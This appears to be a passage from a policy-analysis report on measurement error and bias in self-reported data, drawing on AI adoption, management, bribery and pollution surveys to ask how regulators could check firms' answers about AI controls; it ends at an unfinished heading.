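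The survey of workers provides a check on the Census respondents. Anyone who uses AI at work is employed at a firm with some AI use, so the share of people employed at such firms should be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI themselves. But in the United States, firms that reported using AI accounted for 32% of employment, while 41% of workers said they used generative AI. The two surveys cover slightly different workforces, since the Census survey leaves out farms and people without employees, but the most likely explanation is that many workers use AI tools that their firm's respondent did not know about or did not think worth counting.

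Executives may err in the other direction. Allen notes that companies were wary of generative AI when it first became popular, which gave their representatives a reason to play down its use. Senior leaders may now feel pressure to show that they are using it to save money. Nobody has measured either effect, but if both are real, social desirability bias has reversed within about three years, and the reversal explains some of the apparent growth in adoption.

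Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software, looks at what its customers buy instead of surveying them. Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or on how they interpret "business function". But the records miss free tools, as Ramp acknowledges for Google's Gemini, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. They also don't show how a firm uses a subscription.

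### Asking the person in charge of technology

The British government tried to get better-informed answers by choosing its respondents more carefully. In the first edition of its AI adoption survey, in early 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses, asked for the person responsible for technology, and checked that this person knew what technology the business used. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) acknowledges that this approach cannot detect "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without telling management.

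In trial interviews, 20 businesses found the questions clear, but some that didn't use AI thought the survey was irrelevant to them as soon as the introduction mentioned AI. The researchers rewrote the introduction to refer to advances in technology generally. This was an easy way to reduce nonresponse bias, since it gave firms without AI less reason to end the call.

That edition found 16% of businesses using AI. The second, which the government published on 29 October 2026, found 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Among larger firms the share was 52%. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April, so the method and sample size barely changed. That makes the doubling better evidence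 of real growth than the American jump from 10% to 18%. The ONS figures also support it, since use among firms with 10 or more staff rose from around 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026.

British executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, though, reported a rate of 71%, about twice either official figure. Surveys by private bodies fall in between. About half of small and medium-sized firms told the British Chambers of Commerce that they used AI, according to the Institute for Social and Economic Research's *Major jump in tech adoption*. Recamara's *UK businesses bullish on AI* reports that the insurance broker Gallagher found the same share among 200 business leaders.

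In the 2025 edition of the government survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported that people checked or contributed to its output to some extent, and 67% reported significant checking. Yet in longer interviews with 100 of the businesses surveyed, researchers found that very few had any internal guidelines or policies on responsible use. The interviews included businesses without AI, so the two results don't describe the same group. Even so, the pattern is the reverse of the one in British finance, where written policies were far more common than ongoing monitoring.

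A small company can control AI without a written policy. If the owner reads every AI-drafted letter before it goes out, the company has human oversight but would correctly answer "no" to a question about policies. The 2026 edition of the government survey rightly has separate sections on AI usage policies and human oversight, because a company can have one without the other.

Businesses in the 2025 interviews also understood "safe" use of AI differently. Many thought of data protection. Some builders and manufacturers thought of physical safety, and others of complying with regulations. If a regulator asked all of them whether they used AI safely, their answers would refer to different things.

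### Scoring managers' descriptions of their own firms

The AI surveys show how much an overall result can change with the wording and the respondent, but not how wrong any one firm's answer is likely to be. Studies of management practices can be used to estimate this error because they include repeat answers from the same firms. They also cover practices that resemble AI controls, such as tracking performance and responding when something goes wrong.

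The World Management Survey began with Bloom and Van Reenen's 2007 paper, *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*. Interviewers telephone plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers, who are senior enough to have an overview and close enough to the factory floor to know what happens there. The interviewers ask about 18 practices, including how the plant monitors production, sets targets and rewards staff.

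The interviewers ask open questions, because almost any manager would answer "yes" to a closed one such as "Do you track performance?". They ask what the plant measures, how often, who sees the results and what happened after a recent bad one. They then use the manager's answers to score each practice from 1 to 5 against a grid that describes weak, middling and strong practice. The interviewer, rather than the manager, judges whether the plant's habits amount to "tracking performance", and does so in the same way for every plant.

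The interviewers also do not tell managers that they are scoring the answers, so managers have less reason to guess what a top answer would be. The researchers do not tell the interviewers how the firm is performing, because an interviewer who knew that a company was highly profitable might score an ordinary description of its management too highly.

To test the scores, the researchers had a second interviewer call a manager at another plant of the same firm. Among 64 firms in the original study, the correlation between the two scores was 0.73. In *Why Do Management Practices Differ across Firms and Countries?* (2010), Bloom and Van Reenen reported a correlation of 0.51 for a larger set of 222 firms. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two interviews ranked firms identically, and 0 would mean that one score didn't help predict the other.

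At the end of the interview, managers also rated how well managed their own firm was, from 1 to 10, not counting themselves. Although 5 meant average, the typical rating was about 7, and the ratings bore little relation to the interviewers' scores. Managers could give usable descriptions of what their plants did but could not judge how good those practices were. They may have had little to compare them with, since few had seen inside many other companies.

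Survey answers can mislead when firms rate themselves. In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms whether they had a complete or a partial understanding of their AI. A firm with an expert team may answer "partial" because the team is aware of the gaps in its knowledge.

### The same practices on a form

Interviews like these take the better part of an hour and need trained staff. In 2010 the Census Bureau tried a cheaper method. It sent a compulsory form, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, to tens of thousands of manufacturing plants. Its 16 management questions are closed, but most ask for a fact rather than an opinion. One asks what the plant did when a problem arose in production. The options range from taking no action, through fixing the problem, to fixing it and having a process to anticipate such problems. Another asks how many performance indicators the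 plant monitored.

About 500 plants each sent the US Census Bureau two forms completed by different people. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these pairs in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019) to estimate that measurement error accounted for about 45% of the variation in plants' management scores.

The reasoning is fairly simple. Suppose each score is the plant's true score plus a random error, and the two respondents' errors are unrelated. The true score is then the only thing the two forms have in common, and the correlation between them equals the share of variation that is real:

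correlation = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A correlation of about 0.55 therefore implies that about 45% of the variation in scores is measurement error. The same calculation gives 49% for the repeat interviews, which correlated at 0.51. On this measure, a form with closed questions did about as well as trained interviewers, which is encouraging for regulators who can't afford to telephone every firm. The interviews may be more accurate than this suggests, because they covered different plants, so some of the disagreement must reflect real differences between plants. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that about 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm.

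An error share of 45% matters much more for judging one firm than for describing an industry. If a plant scores 20 points above average, the best estimate of its true score is only about 11 points above average, since 55% of the difference is likely to be real. Random errors largely cancel in the average over 30,000 plants, but each company's error remains in a table of ten frontier developers and could easily put it several places too high or too low.

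Averaging independent answers from two respondents per plant would cut the share of error from 45% to about 29%, and adding a third would cut it to about 21%. For a survey of AI controls, one answer could come from the compliance office and another from the engineers who run the systems. Large disagreements between them would also show a regulator where practice may differ from policy.

Comparing repeat answers cannot reveal an error that both respondents make. If the compliance officer and the engineer have both read the firm's AI policy and tick "yes" because of it, their answers agree whether or not anyone follows the policy. The 45% therefore measures inconsistency and does not include any bias towards flattering answers that respondents share.

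Regulators would also struggle to copy the World Management Survey's precautions. A supervised bank would assume that its supervisor was scoring the interview, whatever the interviewer told it. It would also be hard to find an interviewer with no existing opinion of a leading AI company. Asking firms to describe their practices and scoring the answers against a fixed grid would still work in both cases.

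### Rewriting a question about incident plans

Recamara reports that few of the business leaders in the Gallagher survey had incident plans specific to AI. Suppose a regulator asks 100 firms, "Do you have an AI incident response plan?", and all of them answer in good faith. Sixty answer "yes", but 15 of those have only an unapproved draft or a general plan for computer failures that never mentions AI. Five of the firms that answer "no" have a general plan that includes approved instructions for AI failures.

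The regulator could replace the question with four others:

| Rewritten question | Error it removes | Firms that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| On what date did the firm last approve written instructions for handling a harmful failure of an AI system? Include instructions within a wider plan. | Different ideas of what counts as a plan, and answers from memory | 50 |
| On what date did staff last carry out those instructions, in an exercise or a real incident? | Counting a document as an operating practice | 20 within the past year |
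| What is the job title of the person who can order the system switched off, and did that person take part? | Answers from someone who doesn't know who is in charge, and accountability spread over several people | 14 |
| What went wrong on that occasion, and what did the firm change afterwards? | The firm's own rating of how well the plan works | 9 describe a fault and a correction |

To give the date when the firm approved its plan, a respondent has to open the plan and will then see whether it covers AI. Because the question explicitly mentions wider plans, the five firms that had wrongly answered "no" now answer "yes". The total number of "yes" answers falls only from 60 to 50, but 20 firms have changed their answers.

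Asking for the date of the last exercise causes the largest drop, because 30 firms have approved instructions that nobody has used in the past year. Some of these firms may have good plans, but the regulator has no recent evidence that they do, and a "yes" to the original question would have hidden that.

The question about the owner also tests whether the form has reached the right person. A compliance officer asked who can switch off a pricing model will probably need to check with the engineers. If the engineers name someone the officer didn't expect, or nobody, the firm has found a weakness in its plan while filling in the form. The question also asks for one person, whereas the 2024 finance survey let firms name several groups.

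The question about outcomes is based on the approach of the World Management Survey. The regulator asks for a description rather than asking whether the plan is effective, since firms are poor judges of that. Trained staff score the description against a grid without seeing the firm's name. A firm might score low if it only held a meeting about the plan, and high if it timed how long it took to switch the system off, found the delay too long, fixed it and tested again. The five firms that took part fully but found no faults are harder to score, because they may have an excellent plan or may have set themselves an easy exercise.

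However, specific questions increase item nonresponse, because some firms that would have ticked a box will leave a date blank. The regulator must not count a blank as "never". Offering "never" and "do not know" as separate answers reduces this confusion, and the Census Bureau's experience suggests that many respondents will use "do not know" honestly. Specific questions also make accidental false answers less likely, though a respondent willing to invent an exercise can also invent its date.

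## Surveys that ask firms about bribery

Most of the wrong answers described so far came from people who misread a question or did not know what their firm was doing. But a manager who has paid a bribe usually knows it and has good reason to deny it. Economists measuring how common bribery is have therefore had to estimate how many managers hide it. Their studies are the best evidence available on how firms distort their answers about sensitive conduct.

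Social desirability bias, the part of measurement error that favours answers that look good or lawful, can have several motives. Some respondents want to make a good impression, even on a stranger and about something trivial. Kraay and Murrell, in *Misunderestimating Corruption* (2016), cite a Chicago study in which 19% of respondents falsely claimed to have a library card. Others fear a penalty. The Duke Center for International Development's *Using List Experiments to Reveal the True Frequency and Scale of Bribery* (2023) distinguishes the social stigma of bribery from its legal consequences, and people who pay bribes face both. An employee with nothing personal at stake may also describe the firm too favourably out of loyalty, but bribery studies can't show much about this because most of their respondents ran the business themselves.

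A survey method that addresses one motive for misreporting may do nothing about another. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed the research on sensitive questions and concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design. Qualtrics' *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions* describes their comparison of seven experiments on illegal drug use, in which people typically admitted more on a form they filled in themselves than to an interviewer. Such a form spares people embarrassment, but it does much less to reassure a firm that fears its regulator, because the regulator will read the form with the firm's name on it.

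Tourangeau and Yan also found that misreporting depends on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. In a survey of AI controls, firms that lack good controls are tempted to claim them, while the rest can tell the truth, so nearly all the errors raise the published figure.

### Tossing a coin before answering

In 1965 Warner proposed randomised response, a way of asking sensitive questions. In a common version, the respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a respondent said "yes" because of the coin or because it was true.

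Suppose a regulator uses this method to ask 1,000 firms whether they put an AI system into use last year without the approval their own policy requires, and 200 of them did. All 200 answer "yes", whichever way the coin falls. Of the other 800, about 400 get heads and also answer "yes". The regulator receives about 600 "yes" answers and works backwards:

share answering yes = ½ + ½ × share that did it

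share that did it = 2 × share answering yes − 1 = 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 20%

The tosses will rarely split exactly in half, so the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of about 2.8 percentage points. The regulator could be fairly confident that the true share was between 14% and 26%. Honest, direct answers from every firm would have given exactly 20%, so this method loses some precision in order to protect respondents.

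The method also fails badly if some respondents don't trust it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 always answer "no", even when they get heads, and are as likely as the rest to have skipped an approval. The number of "yes" answers falls to 540 and the estimate to 8%. If the same 100 had answered "no" to a direct question, the estimate would have been 18%. Randomised response is therefore worth using only if it makes respondents much more candid, and it seems to make them only slightly more so. *Identifying Reticent Respondents* (Azfar and Murrell, 2009) cites a review by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues in which people underreported sensitive acts by 45% on average in ordinary surveys and by 38% with randomised response.

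### Answers that are too innocent

Azfar and Murrell reasoned that if people who distrust the coin say "no" too often, a series of coin questions can reveal who they are. In 2004 interviewers put ten such questions to senior people at 514 Romanian businesses, with a new toss for each. Seven asked about conduct such as underpaying taxes, cheating suppliers or dismissing someone unfairly. Three covered milder matters, such as using the office telephone for personal business, so that a cautious respondent could sometimes say "yes" without affecting the results from the other seven.

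Even a respondent who had never done any of the seven things would answer "no" to all of them only if the coin came up tails seven times in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 128, or 0.8%, which would be about four people in the sample. About 10% of the sample answered "no" to all seven. Azfar and Murrell classed these respondents and three people who refused to take part in the exercise, 54 in total, as reticent, meaning that they sometimes give knowingly false answers to avoid suspicion.

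The interviewers had already asked everyone ordinary questions about informal payments to officials. Only 3.7% of the reticent group admitted to a payment, compared with 15.4% of the others. About 22% of the reticent group gave no answer about payments, compared with 3.9% of the others. A survey body that treats missing answers as random would overlook that nonresponse and false denials come from the same group.

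Azfar and Murrell give two reasons to doubt that the reticent were more honest in business and merely disliked saying "yes" to something they had not done. First, 70% of this group said lying in one's own interest was never justified, and nearly all of them then gave a set of answers that was almost certainly false. Second, households reported more corruption in the regions where more businesspeople were reticent, the opposite of what one would expect if reticent people came from less corrupt places. This evidence is convincing for the group as a whole, though it can't prove that any particular member lied.

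The answers about values also help to separate fear of the law from concern for image. Among reticent respondents, 91% said that fare dodging is never justified, compared with 69% of the others. Nobody faces prosecution for telling an interviewer that it sometimes is, so concern for image must account for at least part of the gap.

The 54 were only the most obvious cases, because a reticent person who says "yes" once escapes the test. To estimate the full number, Azfar and Murrell extended the formula for randomised response, with r as the share of respondents who are reticent:

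share answering yes = (1 − r) × (½ + ½ × share that did it)

On the question about cheating suppliers or clients, 42% answered "yes". An earlier survey had found that 58% of Romanian businesses had been sued in commercial court within a year, and Azfar and Murrell assumed that half as many, 29%, had ever cheated anyone. The formula then gives r = 35%. Correcting for this reticence raised the estimated share of firms making informal payments by a third, from 14.9% to 19.9%. The 29% is a guess, but a higher figure would have made the correction larger.

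### How far the answers understate bribery

The Romanian correction assumed that reticent managers had paid bribes as often as candid ones. Kraay and Murrell dropped that assumption when they analysed a World Bank survey of 527 firms in Peru. They jointly estimated the share of reticent respondents, how often a reticent respondent answers falsely, and the rates of bribery among reticent and candid respondents. They inferred these from the number of "yes" answers to a direct question about bribery and to seven coin questions, and from how those answers varied and correlated with one another.

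For every 100 Peruvian firms, their results work out roughly as follows:

| | Reticent | Candid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Involved in bribery | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Involved, and deny it | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Involved, and say so | 12 | 8 | 19 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. A conventional survey report would have given the 19%, about a third of the estimated true rate. The correction is much larger than in Romania mainly because the firms most involved in bribery were also the ones concealing it.

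The estimate of 58% has a standard error of about 17 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%. The model behind it assumes that the same rate of wrongdoing applies to all the questions, although underpaying tax and bribing an official are different acts. The direct question was about firms like the respondent's own, so treating a "yes" as an admission is an interpretation. But even the bottom of the range is above 19%, so the evidence that firms understated bribery is much stronger than the evidence that they understated it by a factor of three.

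Kraay and Murrell applied the same model to household surveys in nine Asian countries, where the corrected rates of corruption were on average 1.7 times the reported ones. The correction was small in Indonesia, from 7% to 9%, and large in India, from 21% to 49%. It also changed the order of countries. Pakistanis reported less corruption than Thais (15% against 20%), but Pakistan's corrected rate was higher (33% against 31%). A ranking based on direct answers can therefore make a country look better because its people are less candid, and the same could happen when companies are ranked by their own answers.

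Surveys in other countries also suggest that firms under-report bribery. In *Does respondent reticence affect the results of corruption surveys?* (2010), Clausen, Kraay and Murrell classed 13.1% of respondents to a World Bank survey in Nigeria as very likely to be reticent. These respondents admitted to less than others when the wording implied that they had personally done wrong. This suggests that softer wording might help, but in the Romanian study, admission rates were virtually the same whether managers were asked about their own firm or about "businesses like yours". In *The silence of corruption* (2011), Jensen and Rahman used randomised response to detect false answers in Bangladesh. They concluded that the usual measures understate business bribery and that existing methods of getting firms to tell the truth have limited effect.

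Some respondents avoid the question about bribes by denying that they ever met an official. The Romanian researchers had chosen only firms that were due to deal with the relevant agencies, yet seven respondents reported no contact, four of them from the small reticent group. *Doing the Survey Two-Step* examines surveys that ask first about a visit and then about a bribe. It estimates that standard measures understated the share of respondents with a bribe interaction by 12% in Nigeria and 90% in Turkey, and that in some countries denied visits contributed more to the understatement than denied bribes did. Firms can avoid questions in AI surveys the same way, because a firm that says it doesn't use AI, or has had no incidents, usually skips every question that follows.

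### Hiding the answer in a list

A list experiment protects respondents without asking them to say "yes" to something they haven't done. The survey body divides firms at random into two groups and gives one of them a short list of harmless activities. The other group gets the same list with the sensitive activity added. Each firm reports only how many of the activities it has carried out, without saying which. Because chance alone decided which firms got the longer list, any difference between the two averages beyond random variation must come from the added item:

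share that did it = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

Malesky, Gueorguiev and Jensen's *Monopoly Money* (2015) used this method in three yearly surveys in Vietnam, with answers from 19,363 domestic and 3,888 foreign firms. The question was about registering a business. The harmless activities were following the procedures on a website, hiring a consultant or law firm, and looking for a local partner that was already registered. The longer list added paying an "informal charge", the usual Vietnamese term for this kind of bribe. Firms given the longer list reported an average of 1.502 activities and the others 1.307, so about 19.5% of firms had paid.

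Researchers must choose the harmless items carefully, because a firm that had done all three and also paid a bribe would have to answer "four" and so reveal the bribe. Malesky and colleagues found that few firms in the group without the bribery item chose the highest or lowest count. However, the method does not correct for nonresponse, and only about 30% of the domestic firms and 25% of the foreign ones had replied.

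Its other weakness is imprecision, because the harmless activities vary from firm to firm and add noise. Among about 14,800 Vietnamese domestic firms in sectors open to foreign investors, the estimated bribery rate was 20.8%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Among 114 foreign firms in the most restricted sectors, it was 48.1%, with a standard error of 18.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 85%.

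In the earlier AI example, 500 of the 1,000 firms would receive each list. If firms reported an average of 1.3 activities on the short list and 1.5 on the long one, the difference would again give an estimate of 20%. If the counts varied about as much as they did in Vietnam, the standard error would be about 6.3 percentage points, more than twice that of the coin method.

### Why neither method works for ten companies

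Now suppose the regulator asks ten frontier developers the coin question, and two of them have put a system into use without the required approval. Those two answer "yes", and about four of the other eight get heads and do the same. Six "yes" answers give the correct estimate of 20%. But eight tosses give exactly four heads only 27% of the time. With three heads the estimate is zero, and with two it is minus 20%. The regulator would get an estimate of zero or less in 36% of attempts, and one of at least 40% equally often.

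With the list method, each group would have five developers, so the estimate would move by 20 percentage points if one developer reported three activities instead of two. The Duke Center for International Development had this problem with a small group of Vietnamese restaurants. Restaurants whose list had only harmless activities reported an average of 0.2 activities, and those whose list also included gifts to inspectors reported 1.7. The difference implies that 150% of restaurants paid bribes.

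The table shows how quickly precision falls as the number of firms gets smaller, assuming the true rate is 20% and list answers vary about as much as in Vietnam.

| Firms answering | Standard error, coin method | Standard error, list method |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (one round of the US Census Bureau's business survey) | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 118 (the British finance survey of 2024) | 8 points | 18 points |
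| 10 | 28 points | 63 points |

A statistical office with a large sample could use either method. The British financial regulators would learn little from the list method, and neither method would work in a survey of frontier developers.

Asking again would reduce the noise but would also expose the companies. If each developer answered the same coin question ten times, one with nothing to hide would say "no" about five times, while a guilty one would say "yes" every time. Even a single round reveals a lot if the responses include company names. Every honest "no" clears a company, and each of the six that said "yes" now has a one in three chance of being guilty. A regulator could visit all six, though it could do little if 600 firms were under that much suspicion.

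The list gives developers no better protection, because much of what they do is public. If a regulator already knows that a company carried out exactly two of the harmless activities, an answer of "three" reveals that it also carried out the sensitive one. A developer's lawyers would also be reluctant to approve a return containing a "yes" produced by a coin toss. Surveying developers' staff anonymously would provide many more respondents, but they would answer for themselves, not for the company.

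### Whether bribery is a fair comparison

A manager who admits to bribery risks prosecution. Lacking an AI control often breaks no law, so a bank that admits to weak monitoring of its models may face only awkward questions from its supervisor. For that reason alone, one would expect firms to be more candid about AI than about bribery, and many British financial firms did admit that they only partly understood the AI they used.

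The bribery surveys, however, were less threatening in another way. The interviewers worked for research firms, the World Bank or Gallup, none of which could punish a respondent, and the World Bank's interviewers in Peru stressed confidentiality. Answers to a regulator's survey, by contrast, go straight to a body that can act on them. An admission about AI can also harm a firm even if it doesn't reveal a crime. For example, if a developer's safety framework promises to test every model before release, reporting that it skipped a test contradicts its own public statement.

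The respondents differed too. The typical Romanian firm had about five employees, so the person answering was often protecting their own business. Older Romanians were more likely to be reticent, which Azfar and Murrell attribute to years under a repressive government. A compliance officer at a large British bank has less at stake personally and no such history, but colleagues will review the answer before the bank submits it. None of these studies measured how such review affects answers.

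It would be a mistake to apply the Peruvian factor of three to a survey of AI controls, since the size of the bias varied enormously even between countries that used the same questions about bribery. It is safer to infer the direction of the bias, at least for questions where one answer is plainly embarrassing, such as whether a firm has ignored its own approval process.

AI surveys also tend to ask firms about good practices rather than wrongdoing, so the Chicago library card study may be a closer parallel than the bribery surveys. Researchers in Chicago could count the false claims because the library kept records of its members. A firm that operates an AI control should have records too, such as test results and signed approvals, which a regulator can ask to see. Bribes seldom leave such records, which is why economists had to use the coin and list methods.

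## Factories that report their own pollution

Bribery leaves few traces, but researchers with the right instruments can measure what comes out of a chimney or a drain and compare it with what the factory reported. American plants estimate their own emissions and send the figures to the government. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the plants likely to pollute most must hire an auditor to take readings. In both places a bad figure can bring trouble with the regulator, so plants have much the same reason to understate their pollution as a bank has to play down weak AI controls to its supervisor.

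### American emissions and the air around them

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database that Congress created in 1986. It covers nearly 650 chemicals and chemical categories. According to EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release*, 22,880 facilities reported for that year, and together they released or disposed of 4.25 billion pounds of these chemicals.

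A factory may calculate the pollution it reports instead of measuring it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe one method, in which a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. Suppose a plant buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent, estimates that 98,000 pounds went into its products, and reports a release of 2,000 pounds. If only 97,000 pounds went into the products, the plant released 3,000 pounds, and an honest error of about 1% has led it to understate its pollution by a third.

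*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) tested the inventory in two ways. It first compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA's air monitors. Plants reported large drops in emissions over the years, but the monitors did not always record similar drops.

The second test used only the first digit of each number. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law:

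share of numbers beginning with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The pattern arises because a quantity of 100 has to double before its first digit becomes 2, while a quantity of 900 has to grow by only 11% before its first digit returns to 1. People who make up numbers seldom reproduce it. Some honest sets of figures don't follow it either, so de Marchi and Hamilton expected first digits to become steadily rarer from 1 to 9 in the plants' reports where they did so in the monitor readings. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, failed this test, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of these chemicals.

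Neither test can establish that anyone lied. A strange pattern of digits could come from managers inventing low figures or from engineers guessing in round numbers, and it doesn't show whether the reports were too high or too low. The comparison with monitors does suggest a direction, since the reported improvement was sometimes larger than the measured one. But a monitor picks up all the pollution around it, including from traffic and from businesses too small to report, so a mismatch can't identify which plant got its figures wrong. Lead and nitric acid are heavily regulated, which gives plants a motive to understate their emissions and makes deliberate misreporting more plausible.

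EPA also looks for errors in the reports without visiting plants. EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, as it stood in January 2017, lists warning signs that include a large change from earlier reports, the same quantities in several parts of the form for more than two years, and figures that differ significantly from what the plant reported to other EPA programmes. These checks cost little and should catch much carelessness, but a plant that invents a plausible figure and gives it to every programme would pass them.

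### Auditors who depended on the plants they audited

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat tried to get better information by requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

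The formal safeguards were strict. An audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor could expect more business from a reputation for leniency than from reporting violations.

Plants that reported a payment for their audit had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The Board believed that the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and its review of them was mostly a formality.

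*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the Board. The test covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to new rules and 240 stayed on the old ones.

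| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever it had agreed | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the back-checks |

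Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges visit a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in each plant, so their readings should have been similar to the auditors'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in boiler smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. A reading there makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

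Some of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, whereas the back-checks came as a surprise. But this cannot explain why the auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found. An auditor who wrote down a figure just under the limit without taking a sample would overstate pollution at very clean plants and understate it at plants over the limit. The low prices of the audits also suggest that auditors skipped the sampling.

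### What the new rules changed

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that figure by about 80%.

| | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

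The particulate figures show that some false reporting survived, since auditors still placed far more plants just below the limit than the back-checks did.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's reports under each. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the reports improved not only because better auditors joined the new scheme. The firms evidently knew how to report accurately and did so when their income no longer depended on the plant they audited.

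Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their average.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. Several plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, which made the average effect larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

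The Board's penalties explain why the worst polluters responded most. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, so mainly the worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate report. Without any penalties, auditors might have become just as honest without reducing pollution.

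The four changes were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Paying for accuracy may have helped, because the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and something else may have changed at the same time. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would give an auditor more money for the same invented figures, and with back-checks alone, plants would still prefer lenient auditors. A regulator that copied only the cheapest change could not count on the same result.

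Roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted no audit each year, although the law allowed the Board to close them for it. The fall in pollution was smaller among plants that did submit one. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants had not submitted audits. Compulsory reporting can therefore have the same bias as the voluntary British surveys of AI in finance.

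### Plants that turned themselves in

Under its Audit Policy, in place since 1995, EPA can reduce or waive the penalty for a plant that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

Most of the violations that plants disclosed were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping. They also note that the discount does not cover the part of a fine meant to take back what the plant saved by breaking the rule. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor guide to how much serious pollution there is.

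Disclosure may still reveal something about the plant. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that plants that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the analysis, in their 2008 working paper, compared 688 plants that disclosed with about 19,300 that did not, matched by industry and by their record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After disclosure, accidental and other one-off releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at the disclosing plants relative to the others.

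The whole improvement seems to have come from plants that already had clean records. Their one-off releases fell by 23% relative to those at similar plants that had not disclosed violations. Toffel and Short found no clear change among plants with recent violations. Such plants disclosed violations too, so a regulator that trusted every disclosure would have trusted some plants that did not improve.

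These results rely on figures for one-off releases that the plants themselves reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant that had just promised EPA it would behave well had an extra reason to report few accidents. But a plant that had begun to check itself more thoroughly would probably have noticed more of them, so the bias could run either way. Even if the improvement was real, disclosure may not have caused it, because a new manager who takes the rules seriously might both disclose old violations and repair the tanks.

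Fear of inspection seems to encourage plants to report themselves. Toffel and Short's 2007 draft reviews earlier research and reports that plants were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when EPA had singled them out for closer attention. It concludes that companies are most likely to confess "when they fear they will get caught". Other research on the policy found no such link.

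Disclosure also reduced inspections by 17% on average and by 23% for plants with clean records, but not for plants with poor records. Toffel and Short consider the reduction deserved, but it makes an improving compliance record harder to interpret, because a plant that is inspected less will usually receive fewer citations. To learn whether self-policing works, a regulator has to keep inspecting some of the plants it trusts, even when those visits seem a waste of money.

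### When it pays to confess

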